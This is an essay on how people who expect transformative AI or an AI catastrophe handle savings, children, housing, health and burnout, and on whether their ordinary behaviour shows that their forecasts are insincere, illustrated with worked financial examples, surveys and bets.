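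AI could affect births through people's finances without being named in surveys, since someone who puts off a child because their job feels insecure may tell a pollster that the reason is cost. The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 73% of American adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Space Daily's *A UN survey of 14,000 adults* (2026) reports that one in five people in the United Nations Population Fund's 2025 survey expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and that the obstacles included insecure work and fear of the future. Worry about AI might be part of either obstacle, but nobody can tell how much. Demographers are still discussing how AI might change birth rates, as in *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (2025), a debate essay in the *Vienna Yearbook of Population Research*.

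Climate change offers a better test, because researchers have studied it for longer. *Fertility survey results* (Population Connection, 2025) found that worries about the state of the world had the biggest impact on the plans of several groups, including younger women and adults who now wanted fewer children than before. Population Connection campaigns for slower population growth, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. *Most Americans who aren't having children don't want to* (Cohen, 2026) re-examined a 2024 Pew survey that gave adults without children ten possible reasons for not having them. Personal preferences, such as not wanting children or wanting other things more, dominated the answers. Among people under 50 who were unlikely ever to have children, 57% said they just didn't want to, 38% called the state of the world a major reason, and 26% said the same of the environment.

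Respondents could pick several major reasons, so 26% is not the share who would have had children in a safer climate. Someone who never wanted children may also find the climate an easier reason to give. To learn whether worry changes births, researchers have to follow the same people for years. Lockwood, Powdthavee and Oswald did this in Britain in *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (2024). After allowing for many other differences, they found that a person with no interest in green behaviour was about 60% more likely to go on to have a child than a deeply committed environmentalist.

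That suggests people act on the concern, although the study measured green habits and did not test whether those who said they would stay childless did so. Committed environmentalists may also differ from other people in ways the survey did not measure. They are a minority, so even a large effect on them would hardly change a national birth rate. The same may be true of people with short timelines, since birth statistics wouldn't show it if everyone who shares Kokotajlo's forecast stopped at one child.

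### What parents have changed

Parents who expect transformative AI seem to have changed less about their children's lives than about their own. Wise's children go to the local public school, partly because the pandemic persuaded her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She has tried to become "more grasshopper, less ant", which means more hugs and more travel, even when the children miss school for it. Both changes would be good for the children even if she is wrong about AI. She doesn't want to be "a crackpot" who leaves them unprepared for a fairly normal future.

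Parents disagree more about which skills to teach. A friend told Wise that children shouldn't build their self-image around a career, since careers may not last. Other parents encourage their children to play with AI so that they grow up used to it. Wise doesn't, because she thinks the risk that a child falls in love with a chatbot, or ends up in some other strange state of mind, outweighs the benefit. One father of four sons noted that his own job didn't exist when he was their age, so nobody could have advised him to train for it. Wise expects that in many futures nothing parents teach will make much difference, and she prepares her children for the futures in which it could.

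She says little to her children about AI. One daughter became interested in extinction after learning about the dinosaurs and used to check the window for asteroids, but the children worry more about pandas and the climate, which they hear about outside the family. Saying little is easier with small children than with teenagers, who read the news themselves.

Prior reported a survey in which one in seven American parents said they had cut college savings. In a 529 plan, a US education savings account, growth is tax-free if the money pays for education. Otherwise, the family owes income tax and a 10% penalty on the growth, but not on what they paid in. For example, if a parent invests $5,000 at a child's birth and it grows by 5% a year for 18 years, the gain is about $7,000. If the family then spends all the money on something else, they owe a penalty of about $700, plus income tax on the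 gain.

| Where the money was, and its use | Left after tax |
|---|---|
| 529 plan, spent on college | $12,000 |
| 529 plan, spent on something else | $9,800 |
| Ordinary account, spent on anything | $11,000 |

The table uses the same tax rates as the retirement example. The plan is better if the child has more than about a 53% chance of needing the money for education, counting only futures in which the family survives. On the 30-year-old's odds, 37% of those futures are ordinary. The plan is therefore better if college still costs money in at least a quarter of the changed worlds, which seems plausible, but the margin is thin. A parent who doubts this can save the same amount in an ordinary account and lose little if the child does go to college. Giving up saving altogether is much harder to justify, because a child who grows up in a world without jobs may need the money more than a student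 would.

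## Health, home and the pace of daily life

Most decisions about daily life are smaller and easier to reverse than having a child. Someone with short timelines can rent in another city or take a long trip this year and go back to old habits the next. Many people make such changes without calculation, often while they are still upset by the forecast.

### What forum members changed

People described these changes in an EA Forum thread, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*. Most of them seem to have posted before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One member's AI timeline had shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They likened this to "a terminal diagnosis", made worse by uncertainty and by having few people to share it with. They sought counselling, and antidepressants helped. They kept saving for retirement but spent more freely, gave more parties for the people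 they loved, and donated only to efforts to prevent extinction.

Another member compared the danger to a cancer diagnosis, somewhere between prostate and colorectal, except that everyone else in the world had the disease too and hardly anyone would believe it. That member had several months of worse insomnia and other problems, then mostly recovered. Someone else spent a few weeks in a daze after reading an essay by Yudkowsky, and calmed down partly because dying in 20 years instead of 50 still felt like "a really long time in the future".

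People who took the same forecasts calmly had less reason to answer, so nobody can tell from the thread how common such distress is. The answers are more useful as examples of what people do once they believe a forecast.

### Where to live, and whether to buy

One parent in the thread was spending two thirds of the time in San Francisco for work while their wife and child lived in Boston. In 2019 this parent had thought transformative AI was 30 years away, and if they still thought so, they would probably have settled in Boston, even if their work suffered somewhat. If transformative AI came ten years later than they now expected and the arrangement lasted until then, the parent would spend more than six and a half of those years away from their child. A family like this could set an end date for the arrangement or try moving together.

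Buying a home is a less drastic decision than it may seem, because a home is useful from the first day. Suppose buying and later selling a $400,000 home costs $36,000 in fees and taxes, and owning it saves $6,000 a year compared with renting. Someone with no AI forecast breaks even after six years. If owning pessimistically has no advantage over renting once transformative AI arrives, a buyer with the 30-year-old's odds has to plan to stay about 7.6 years to break even on average. Someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is less than about four years away would never expect to recover the costs and would do better to rent.

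As with other loans, the bigger risk is losing a salary while still in debt, so the buyer is safer with a mortgage they could pay from savings for a while. But if land keeps its value when wages don't, an owner with a small fixed payment would be better off than a tenant. Americans buying a first home can also withdraw up to $10,000 from an IRA toward the purchase without the 10% early-withdrawal penalty.

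### Why health may matter more

A shorter expected future seems to make health less important, since there are fewer years to protect. One thread member ate slightly less carefully. Another, aged 34, stopped buying NMN, a supplement sold to slow ageing, because any effects would take decades to notice. But someone else still cared just as much about living long, especially in case AI development slowed down.

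Suppose a 35-year-old who would otherwise live to 80 dies in a road accident. Without an AI forecast, they lose 45 years of life. On the 30-year-old's odds, they lose about 37 years on average, because a catastrophe might have killed them anyway. But there was also a 71% chance that transformative AI would have arrived within those 45 years and left them alive, and it might then have led to medicine that added 100 years to their life. If that happened in only about 11% of those cases, the average loss would be back to 45 years. If it happened in half of them, the average loss would be about 73 years.

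Nobody has a good estimate of the chance of such medicine, and 100 years is an arbitrary figure. But the calculation still shows that a person who thinks AI might greatly lengthen lives has a strong reason to survive until then. That favours anything that prevents death in the next decade or two, such as careful driving, treating high blood pressure and getting help for severe depression. Habits that bring benefits only at 75 become less important, since by then the person will probably either be dead or have much better medicine.

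Exercise is worthwhile in either case because it improves sleep and mood within weeks. The member who gave up NMN also feared frailty and dementia more than death, which is a good reason to keep exercising.

One member thought the benefits of Adderall, a stimulant, now better justified the harm they believed it might do to their brain. That reasoning assumes a short life, which the 30-year-old's odds don't support. Brain damage would also be an even greater loss to someone who lived another century.

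### Trips, parties and slow projects

Time with friends is rewarding right away, so its value hardly depends on whether the forecast is right. The member who gave up NMN wanted to visit some climbing crags while it was still possible. Travel costs more than seeing friends, and an extra $3,000 trip every year from 30 to 40 would leave the 30-year-old with about $128,000 less at 65, at the 5% return used for pensions. One or two trips that require a strong body are easier to justify, because climbers get weaker with age whatever happens with AI.

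Projects that take years are harder to judge. The same member dropped work on group rationality because it seemed too slow to help with AI. People can also give up on quick projects for no good reason. Because timelines seemed short, makataomu (2026) put off writing *Mental health on the (AI) periphery*, a short post about neglecting mental health, for about six months. It was published on 30 November, when timelines were still short. By the 30-year-old's odds, transformative AI had about a 3% chance of arriving during those six months.

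### Working flat out or at a steady pace

Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, and that their own work could help prevent it, can always find a reason to work another hour. Suppose a person working as hard as they can gets 30% more done each year than at a steady pace, but burns out after three years. The table shows their total output, measured in years of steady work, if the critical period ends after three years and if it ends ten years later than that.

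| Pace | Period lasts 3 years | Period lasts 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 13 |
| Flat out, then a year off and a steady pace | 3.9 | 12.9 |
| Flat out, then leaves the field | 3.9 | 3.9 |

If burnout takes away one year of work, the two approaches produce almost the same amount by the later date. If it ends the person's career in the field, working flat out gains 0.9 years of work when the forecast is right and loses 9.1 when it is wrong. Someone choosing between only these two dates would then have to be 91% sure of the earlier one for working flat out to break even. The table also leaves out what the person loses at home.

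Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if transformative AI is two to ten years away, with direct work mattering most towards the shorter end of that range. But it points out that a longer wait gives people time to build resources and understanding, and ten years is far too long to work flat out. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, told 80,000 Hours that even an athlete who cares only about winning the Olympics needs real rest, and that running a whole race at top speed leads to injury.

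*Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025) proposes that if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in June 2025, people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. After the advances of 2026, few people with short timelines would agree that little has changed. Still, anyone working as hard as they can could decide now when they will slow down, since a new forecast may always seem to justify another year at the same pace.

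### How common is burnout?

Greenberg's team surveyed people working on AI, animal welfare and other causes they considered especially important, and between 60 and 110 answered each question. Among respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off after work, 59% reported some burnout, 56% felt guilt and 54% felt anxiety or worry. The median respondent reported six problems. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but 52% said these problems hurt their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

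The figures may be too high if people who are struggling were keener to answer the survey, or too low because it missed people who had already burned out and left. Hazell (2026), in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, asked an AI model to estimate how much work the field loses to these problems. The model estimated 6–7%, with a likely range of 3–13%, and Hazell guessed that the real loss was larger. The estimate is rough, and the small survey behind it also covered other causes.

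A commenter on Hazell's post doubted that extinction risk was the main cause of distress among people in AI safety, and cited a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in which 51% had considered leaving because work was harming their mental health. Another replied that AI safety is better funded than academia, so similar distress in AI safety suggests an extra burden. A third pointed out that many newcomers to the field move between fellowships lasting a few months, much as postdocs move between longer contracts. Job insecurity probably explains a good part of the distress, and the surge of applicants in 2026 likely made it worse.

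The work also seems hard to leave behind. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a newcomer in the San Francisco Bay Area who burned out quickly, returned to a more conventional path and dropped some of the AI safety work they had done before. The cause seemed to be constant talk about AI, with colleagues over lunch and housemates at home, rather than long hours. According to the Korean newspaper ETNews, the *Financial Times* reported in September 2026 that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental strain. For people in such jobs, living with friends who do something else may help more than working fewer hours.

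### Lewis's advice, and Soares's amendment

People frightened by nuclear weapons faced similar choices. Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, told them to live as they would have when plague struck London almost every year. He argued that they were already going to die, many of them unpleasantly, and that scientists had merely added one more way. He wrote, "let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things", such as working, bathing the children or playing tennis.

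How well Lewis's comparison applies to AI depends on the odds. An American aged 30 has roughly a 2% chance of dying from ordinary causes in the next ten years. For the informed friend, AI adds about one percentage point, so the comparison is fair. For the 30-year-old, it adds 12 points, which makes AI by far the most likely cause of death.

Lewis also considered the reply that the bomb might end civilisation itself. He answered that the universe will eventually become uninhabitable anyway, so anyone who thinks nature is all there is should already have faced that ending. He then argued for belief in God. A reader who agreed with the earlier advice objected that dying out thousands or millions of times sooner matters considerably. The objection is right, and Lewis partly conceded it when he wrote that passengers on a sinking ship would still care if they heard that the boiler might blow up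 now.

Soares accepts the advice about fear but wants people to act as well. In the podcast interview that Gioino reported, he referred to Lewis's tennis players and said, "Let it find us lobbying our governments for nuclear nonproliferation treaties." Lewis included work among his sensible things, so their advice differs less than it seems to. Few people can lobby full-time. For everyone else, one commenter on Hazell's post suggested calling their senator and representative every month or two, deleting Twitter and otherwise not thinking about it too much.

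### Do projects lose their point if humanity ends?

In his lectures *The Afterlife*, later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) explained why a forecast of extinction can make ordinary work feel pointless. He asked his audience to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. He thought most people would lose interest in many of their projects. Cancer researchers would have less reason to go on because a cure may be decades away and would help patients only briefly. Authors would be writing for readers who would soon be gone, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to hand it on to.

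Scheffler turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* to rule out grief for loved ones as the explanation. In the novel, people can no longer have babies, but nobody dies early. He expected that people in that situation would also feel apathy and despair, and perhaps even lose pleasure in food and music. Yet hardly anyone treats it as an emergency that everyone now alive will die within about a century. He concluded that in some respects the birth of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

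The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing the book in Boston Review, replied that this makes humanity a kind of Ponzi scheme. If a life can have value only when valuable lives come after it, then the last generation's lives have none, so neither do the lives of the generation before, and so on back to the beginning. Since humanity will end some day, no life would ever have been worth living, which is absurd. Some things, such as eating with friends, playing games and helping people in distress, must be worthwhile even without future generations. This argument is convincing against the claim that everything depends on future people, but a cancer researcher could accept it and still see less point in going to the laboratory.

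Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, noted that most jobs mainly serve people who are already alive. He gave the example of an artist who learns, halfway through carving an ice sculpture for a single evening, that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy it just as much before it melts, so she has no reason to think it less valuable. People who do lose a project could take up another, such as fighting poverty, that might make their lives as good as they had expected. He added that they could still reasonably grieve for the future they had planned, even if their lives went just as well.

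Scheffler assumed that people would have many years left and that society would go on functioning, but an AI catastrophe might allow neither. The asteroid in his example is also certain, while the 30-year-old thinks humanity will probably survive. The greater threat to their career in cancer research may be that AI finds the cure first. A nurse or a teacher has less to fear from either outcome, because their work benefits patients or pupils this year.

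## Judging from behaviour whether a forecast is sincerely held

A nurse who expects an AI catastrophe has good reason to keep nursing, so to an outsider she looks much like a colleague who doesn't expect one. Several well-known sceptics doubt that people who make extraordinary forecasts are sincere, because so many of them live ordinary lives.

The psychologist Paul Bloom heard a computer science professor tell a festival audience that there was a 99% chance AI would make humanity extinct in about ten years. Afterwards Bloom asked him whether he was saving for his children's education or for retirement. The professor avoided the questions, and Bloom guessed he didn't want to admit that the forecast had no effect on how he lived. A blogger wrote in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026) that believers in imminent doom are "living as they did five, ten, twenty years ago".

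The economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan look at what believers do with money. Cowen urged people who fear AI to insure themselves against a stock market crash. Few do, and in the Marginal Revolution post *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) he suggested that "deep down" they don't expect things to go so badly. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that doomers who took their view seriously "obviously would so borrow".

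Their argument is that someone who sincerely expected catastrophe would live differently, and since these people live like everyone else, they don't fully believe what they say.

### Would a sincere believer live differently?

The sceptics are right about extreme forecasts. The professor's forecast of 99% over ten years amounts to about 37% a year. Unless he minds a poor old age more than the people in the earlier saving tables do, he should save at most 5% of his salary, or nothing if he can count on a state pension. If he borrowed $50,000 over ten years at 10% interest, he would expect to repay only about $13,800 before the end. Caplan is right that he should borrow, provided he can find a lender and accepts that he will be in debt if he is wrong.

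The same loan is a bad deal for most forecasters, because it becomes cheap only when the risk of extinction is above about 9% a year, or 61% over ten years. Soares's "more than 50%" could be above or below that threshold, and Hubinger's "over 10%" is probably far below it. A sincere believer with the 30-year-old's odds saves about a fifth to a quarter of their salary, finishes a degree and has a child if they want one, so nobody could identify them from their behaviour.

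Cowen's challenge is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require anyone to give up their savings. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options, which pay off only if share prices fall a long way within a set period, and investing the rest as usual. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that betting on a fall would be a terrible idea because he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, and would be pointless if AI instead kills everyone. Cowen replied that most bad scenarios include a period of alarm when the owner could sell the puts at a profit.

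The columnist Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, defended the worriers on the same grounds as Chivers. People worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and it paid off well. Some of them recommend call options on the whole market, which pay off if shares rise quickly. For an investor, he argued, the opposite of their position is that AI is a bubble. He also found it a little embarrassing that their position is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

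Cowen doesn't count owning shares as evidence of a sincere forecast, because shares tend to earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI. That is a fair objection to counting Nvidia shares, but a call option can expire worthless if the boom doesn't come. Buying one is therefore evidence that someone expects transformative AI, though not that they expect extinction.

Whether someone worried about an AI catastrophe should buy puts depends on how likely they think one is and how it would unfold. Suppose that $5,000 of puts pays $100,000 if the market crashes within the year, which is a fair price if the chance of a crash is 5%, as other investors believe. Suppose also that half of all AI catastrophes would begin with a crash that left time to sell the puts and spend the money. On Soares's odds, the yearly chance of a crash rises to about 8.3%, so the puts pay about $8,300 on average.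 On the 30-year-old's odds, they pay about $5,800, and the seller's profit margin could easily cancel the $800 gain. If no crash ever came, buying $5,000 of puts a year from 30 to 40 would leave the 30-year-old with about $213,000 less at 65.

Cowen has found a real gap in the behaviour of people who share Soares's odds and expect visible warnings. Some people with those odds reply that there won't be any warnings, because AI systems would control all infrastructure before anyone grew worried. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen answered that the person saying this is already worried, and that it would be strange if a run of cyberattacks persuaded nobody else. He had similarly argued in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that if markets won't fall at all in advance, the worriers must be predicting that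 their own ideas will never spread.

Their ideas have spread since then. By 2026, 73% of American adults told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival. Yet Dow Jones was reporting optimism on Wall Street at the start of December. Public alarm and share prices can rise together if investors expect AI companies to make a lot of money before anything goes wrong. Someone who sincerely believes catastrophe is near could therefore expect plenty of warning without expecting a market crash they could profit from.

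### Have they changed nothing?

Some believers have changed their lives. Soares has paid nothing into a pension for a decade, Blair left MIT, Kokotajlo stopped at one child, and Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Most people with short timelines may well live much as they would have anyway. Most of the worried Boston students in Jurković's estimate stayed enrolled, and both people who answered Annapurna still favoured saving. But nobody seems to have surveyed people with short timelines about what they have changed.

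It is unclear whether Bloom's professor believed the forecast. He may have avoided the questions because he was still saving, or because he had stopped and didn't want to discuss his children's prospects with a stranger.

### What a single choice reveals

A person's *revealed belief* is the probability implied by the sacrifices they make, rather than the one they state. An action is evidence of belief only if believers and non-believers take it at different rates.

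Suppose that 90% of non-believers and 60% of sincere believers save for retirement. Nobody has measured either rate. Among 100 believers and 100 non-believers, 150 people would save, and 60 of them would be believers, so learning that someone saves lowers the chance that they believe from 50% to 40%. Of the 50 who don't save, 40 would be believers, so learning that someone doesn't save raises the chance from 50% to 80%. The table applies the same assumed rates to observers who start with different estimates of that chance.

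| Chance of sincere belief beforehand | After seeing the person save | After seeing the person not save |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 80% | 73% | 94% |

Saving is weak evidence of insincerity because most people save regardless of what they believe. The sceptics' conclusion would follow if sincere believers hardly ever saved. If only 5% of them did, seeing someone save would lower a 50% chance that they were sincere to about 5%. That rate might be right for people who share the professor's 99%. It is far too low for people with the 30-year-old's odds, nearly all of whom should save, so seeing one of them save is almost no evidence about whether they are sincere.

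Not buying puts is even weaker evidence, because hardly any private investors buy them. If 10% of believers and 1% of non-believers bought puts, learning that someone had none would lower the probability that they were a believer only from 50% to 48%.

The 80% also depends heavily on the assumption that only one non-believer in ten fails to save. In the Federal Reserve survey mentioned earlier, barely half of American adults had enough put aside for three months of expenses. If 60% of non-believers and 40% of believers saved, seeing someone save would still lower the probability that they are a believer from 50% to 40%, but seeing someone not save would raise it only to 60%.

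Several ordinary choices together can be weaker evidence of disbelief than they seem, because they may share a cause. Suppose a person saves, stays in their profession and takes out no loans, and that each choice is two thirds as common among believers as among non-believers. If the three were independent, they would lower a 50% probability that the person is a believer to about 23%. They probably aren't, since a cautious temperament would explain all three, and a cautious person may be cautious whatever they believe about AI.

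### A doomsday that researchers could test

In 2011 economists had a chance to measure belief in the end of the world with real money. Harold Camping, a radio preacher, had announced that God would raise the saved to heaven on 21 May and leave everyone else in chaos until He destroyed the Earth that October. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicising this, including on 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May, so a true believer should turn down any sum payable later.

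In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered believers that choice during the two weeks before the date. They set up tables outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Judgment Day soon, but believe nobody can know when it will come. The researchers surveyed 27 people at the Bible study and 29 at the church. From the Bible study group, they excluded two visitors who weren't followers and a mother and daughter who had discussed their answers, which left 23 followers.

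Each participant saw amounts from $1 to $500 and privately circled every one they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew one of the amounts at random. People who had circled that amount received a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead, and the others received $5 at once. Participants had no reason to exaggerate, because their answers couldn't change the amount drawn, only whether they took it.

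The median Adventist wanted at least $7 to wait, which is ordinary impatience for such experiments. Among Camping's followers, 22 of the 23 turned down every later amount below $500, and the other would have accepted $200.

If the value of money rises in proportion to the amount, these answers imply a minimum level of belief. Let p be the chance that life goes on. A person who values $5 now exactly as much as $500 in four weeks has

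5 = p × 500

so p is 1%. Someone who refuses the $500 must think p is lower still, which means more than 99% belief in the prophecy. Part of a refusal could be ordinary impatience. Augenblick and colleagues allowed for that by assuming that the followers were as impatient as the median Adventist, who treated $7 later as worth $5 now. That lowers the figure only slightly, to 98.6%.

The assumption that value is proportional to the amount of money affects the estimate more than impatience does. If $500 felt only ten times as valuable as $5, refusing it would imply just 90% belief. In Augenblick and colleagues' model, refusing it would take even more confidence than the proportional assumption implies, because a believer who had saved nothing would badly need the $500 if life went on. Either way, the belief was very strong. The Adventists' answers make it unlikely that the followers misunderstood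 the choice or distrusted the cheques.

The sample was small, and ethics rules kept the sums modest. About half the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some refused because the choice seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. These people were probably more devout than those who took part, so the results may understate belief in the whole group. The researchers also varied the chance that the choice would count, from 6% to 50%, to see whether belief weakened when acting on it became more expensive. Changing the chance made no visible difference, but 23 people are too few to rule one out.

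Cowen accepted the result, writing in the Marginal Revolution post *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* that such groups seem to "really mean it", at least in an experiment.

Camping's followers sincerely believed his forecast of the Rapture, but it was wrong. Within two hours of the time the Rapture was due in the first time zone, the moderator of a followers' message board had posted a 6,600-word essay proposing midnight in Jerusalem instead. When that passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. Two days after the original date, Camping announced that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place. The Millerites, who followed an earlier American prophecy, also moved their date after 1843, first to 1844 and then, in one branch, to 1874, 1878 and 1881.

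Whether someone sincerely holds a forecast is therefore no guide to its accuracy. A doctor who smokes may be right about lung cancer. Even a perfect test of whether Soares believes his forecast wouldn't change the 30-year-old's odds much, except by showing whether Soares had stated his own odds honestly.

The Camping test would not work for AI forecasters, because they expect little to happen in any given four weeks. By Soares's odds, the risk of extinction in that time is about 0.5%. A sincere believer who felt no impatience would ask for about three cents extra to wait four weeks for the $5.

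### A loan that falls due only if humanity survives

In 2017, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront in a bet described in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. Nobody can collect a bet on extinction after it happens, so the upfront payment gives Yudkowsky the use of $100 even if his forecast is right.

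Suppose someone in Yudkowsky's position could earn 2% a year above inflation. Over 13 years, $100 would grow to about $129, so $200 in 2030 is worth about $155 in 2017. If d is the chance of doom by then, the borrower repays only in the remaining 1 − d of cases. The loan is worth taking if

155 × (1 − d) < 100

which means that d has to be above about 35%.

This calculation assumes that the borrower has no cheaper source of money. Anyone with $100 in savings could spend that and be $129 poorer in 2030 instead of $200. People with savings would do better to refuse Caplan's offer even if they were certain of doom, so refusing it is weak evidence of disbelief. Accepting it for so small a sum may have more to do with making a public point than with belief. Yudkowsky insisted that the announcement mention how strongly he prefers the world to survive and that he was trying to exploit Caplan's record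 of winning bets.

Caplan's side of the bet is equally uninformative. If other investments return the same 2%, lending on these terms is profitable for anyone who thinks doom is less than 35% likely, so his willingness to lend doesn't show whether he gives it a 30% chance or finds the whole idea absurd. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year after inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years.

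In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who campaigns against the development of advanced AI. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Colbourn is borrowing at roughly 20% a year. If he can earn 2% a year on the money, the loan is worth taking only if the chance of doom by then is above about 46%. He has said he thinks AGI is at most five years away and about 90% likely to bring doom, so the bet fits his stated odds.

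Colbourn had earlier accepted a much larger bet on similar terms. His opponent sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn has to repay more than that if AI hasn't killed everyone by the end of 2027. He could lose a serious amount of money, and he can't have accepted the bet just to spend the money on himself, because it went to PauseAI.

Unsurprisingly, few others have followed. An unsecured lender who expects to be repaid in 2030 has no reason to lend a large sum to someone who plans to spend everything before then, so the loans sceptics offer are usually too small to change how the borrower lives.

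### Why sincere people may live ordinary lives

A sincere believer may still save money and gain qualifications as a hedge, since most forecasts leave a good chance of a future in which these are useful. Someone whose median forecast is ten years away also can't plan a final year of spending, because they don't know which year it will be.

People who try to persuade officials or donors have a further reason to look conventional. An activist who told a minister that he had cashed in his pension to stock a bunker would probably not be taken seriously. If he tells her that he still pays into a pension, she may ask why anyone should believe his forecast. Either answer damages his credibility, but the conventional one usually damages it less.

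Much ordinary behaviour is habit. Once an employer sets up pension contributions, they continue until the worker stops them, and many people with alarming forecasts have probably never worked out how likely they are to be able to use their savings.

Some people also accept an argument without feeling its force. An interviewer told Shapira, whose own p(doom) is about 50%, that he agreed with much of Yudkowsky's reasoning but "viscerally" still worried most about nuclear weapons. Shapira replied that he worries about those too, and puts the risk of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age at 1% a year. That is about 10% over ten years, roughly the probability Hubinger gives for extinction by AI. Many people would accept a similar figure for nuclear war without having changed their lives because of it.

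### What people do after a fatal diagnosis

Similarly, few people would say that a seriously ill patient who keeps saving money must disbelieve the doctor's forecast, even though that forecast is personal and often based on good statistics.

People diagnosed with cancer change their finances less than the sceptics would expect. Economists who studied Swedish records found that a first cancer diagnosis close to retirement reduced the value of a lifelong pension by about a third, because patients could expect fewer payments, but made people only 5.5% less likely to choose one. In a laboratory experiment, the economists traced this inertia to the default option, which people tended to accept even when they knew that they would probably die early.

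*What Can Shocks to Life Expectancy Reveal About Bequest Motives?* (Kværner, 2016), a preliminary study of the whole Norwegian population, found that couples tended to save more after a cancer diagnosis, while single people tended to spend more. Kværner's later paper, *How large are bequest motives?*, studied 700,000 people who had received bad news about their life expectancy. It found that they became more likely to give money to their children or other heirs, and gave larger amounts, especially if they were wealthy or the diagnosis was severe.

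*Early Withdrawal of Retirement Savings After a Severe Health Shock* (2025) reports that Australian patients' early pension withdrawals rose significantly in the year they began chemotherapy and the year after. The rise was greatest among those who had lost income or received a terminal diagnosis. Australia has universal health care, so medical bills are unlikely to explain most of the rise. Lost wages explain part of it, but the response to terminal diagnoses suggests that people also saw less reason to leave the money in their pensions.

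These studies partly support the sceptics. Dying people seem to keep saving largely out of concern for a spouse or children, but someone who expects everyone to die has no survivors to provide for and may behave more like the single Norwegians, who spent more. Cancer patients may also be too ill to enjoy spending much, whereas a healthy 30-year-old could travel for years. The best-supported lesson is that many people leave their arrangements as they were even when death is likely, close and certified by a doctor. The same inertia in someone who sees a 12% chance of dying from AI within ten years is therefore poor evidence of insincerity.

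### When a sacrifice has other causes

People can also appear to act on a forecast that they hardly believe. Someone who never liked saving can cite short timelines as a respectable reason for not saving, when they wouldn't have saved anyway. An observer who knew only their bank balance couldn't tell them apart from someone who stopped saving because of the forecast.

Some financial sacrifices matter less to people with high pay. A worker on $84,000 who gives up a $3,000 employer match loses 3.6% of their pay, while an AI researcher on $500,000 loses 0.6%. Yglesias mentions that his worried friends also advised getting a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in its shares, which would have paid off well. Someone who followed that advice could skip a pension for a decade and still retire comfortably, so their lack of pension savings is weak evidence of how likely they think transformative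 AI or catastrophe is.

Status may matter most in a small community whose members share a forecast. A dramatic choice can win respect there, which is why Wise warned against treating childlessness as a sign of dedication. Cowen suspects that the fear works as "social glue" for an in-group, although he admits he dislikes explaining opinions by psychoanalysis. His suspicion is hard to test, and it could be true of some members without being true of the people who do the forecasting. Reports of followers emptying their bank accounts couldn't show sincerity by themselves, because the followers might have been performing for one another. Augenblick and colleagues therefore designed their experiment so that nobody else saw what each person circled.

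### Which choices reveal most

A choice is the strongest evidence that someone sincerely holds a forecast when it would leave them much worse off if the forecast were wrong, is rare among people who don't share it, and has few other explanations. Some choices are consistent with a wide range of forecasts. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone might reasonably spend a whole career on preventing it, so a career in AI safety doesn't show whether they put the chance at 5% or 50%. Giving up a pension is better evidence of a high forecast, because it makes little sense unless the person thinks they are unlikely to use the money.

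The table ranks choices described so far, from most to least revealing. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how often believers and non-believers make each choice.

| Choice | What it suggests | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a large sum and owing more if humanity survives, as Colbourn did | High odds of extinction by a given date | Wanting to fund a cause, publicity |
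| Not having a child one wants, as Kokotajlo did | Short timelines, and work that seems too urgent to interrupt | Money or health, which outsiders can't see |
| Giving up shares to resign in protest, as Coxon did | Serious danger, though perhaps at modest odds | Dislike of the job, attention |
| Leaving a degree with no plan to return, as Blair did | Short timelines | A good job offer |
| Paying nothing into a pension for years, as Soares did | A low chance of using the money | Impatience, high pay |
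| Moving into AI safety work | A risk worth reducing | Interesting work, friends in the field |
| Buying AI shares or call options | Transformation, with or without catastrophe | Chasing past gains |
| Travelling more and seeing friends | Almost nothing | Enjoyment |

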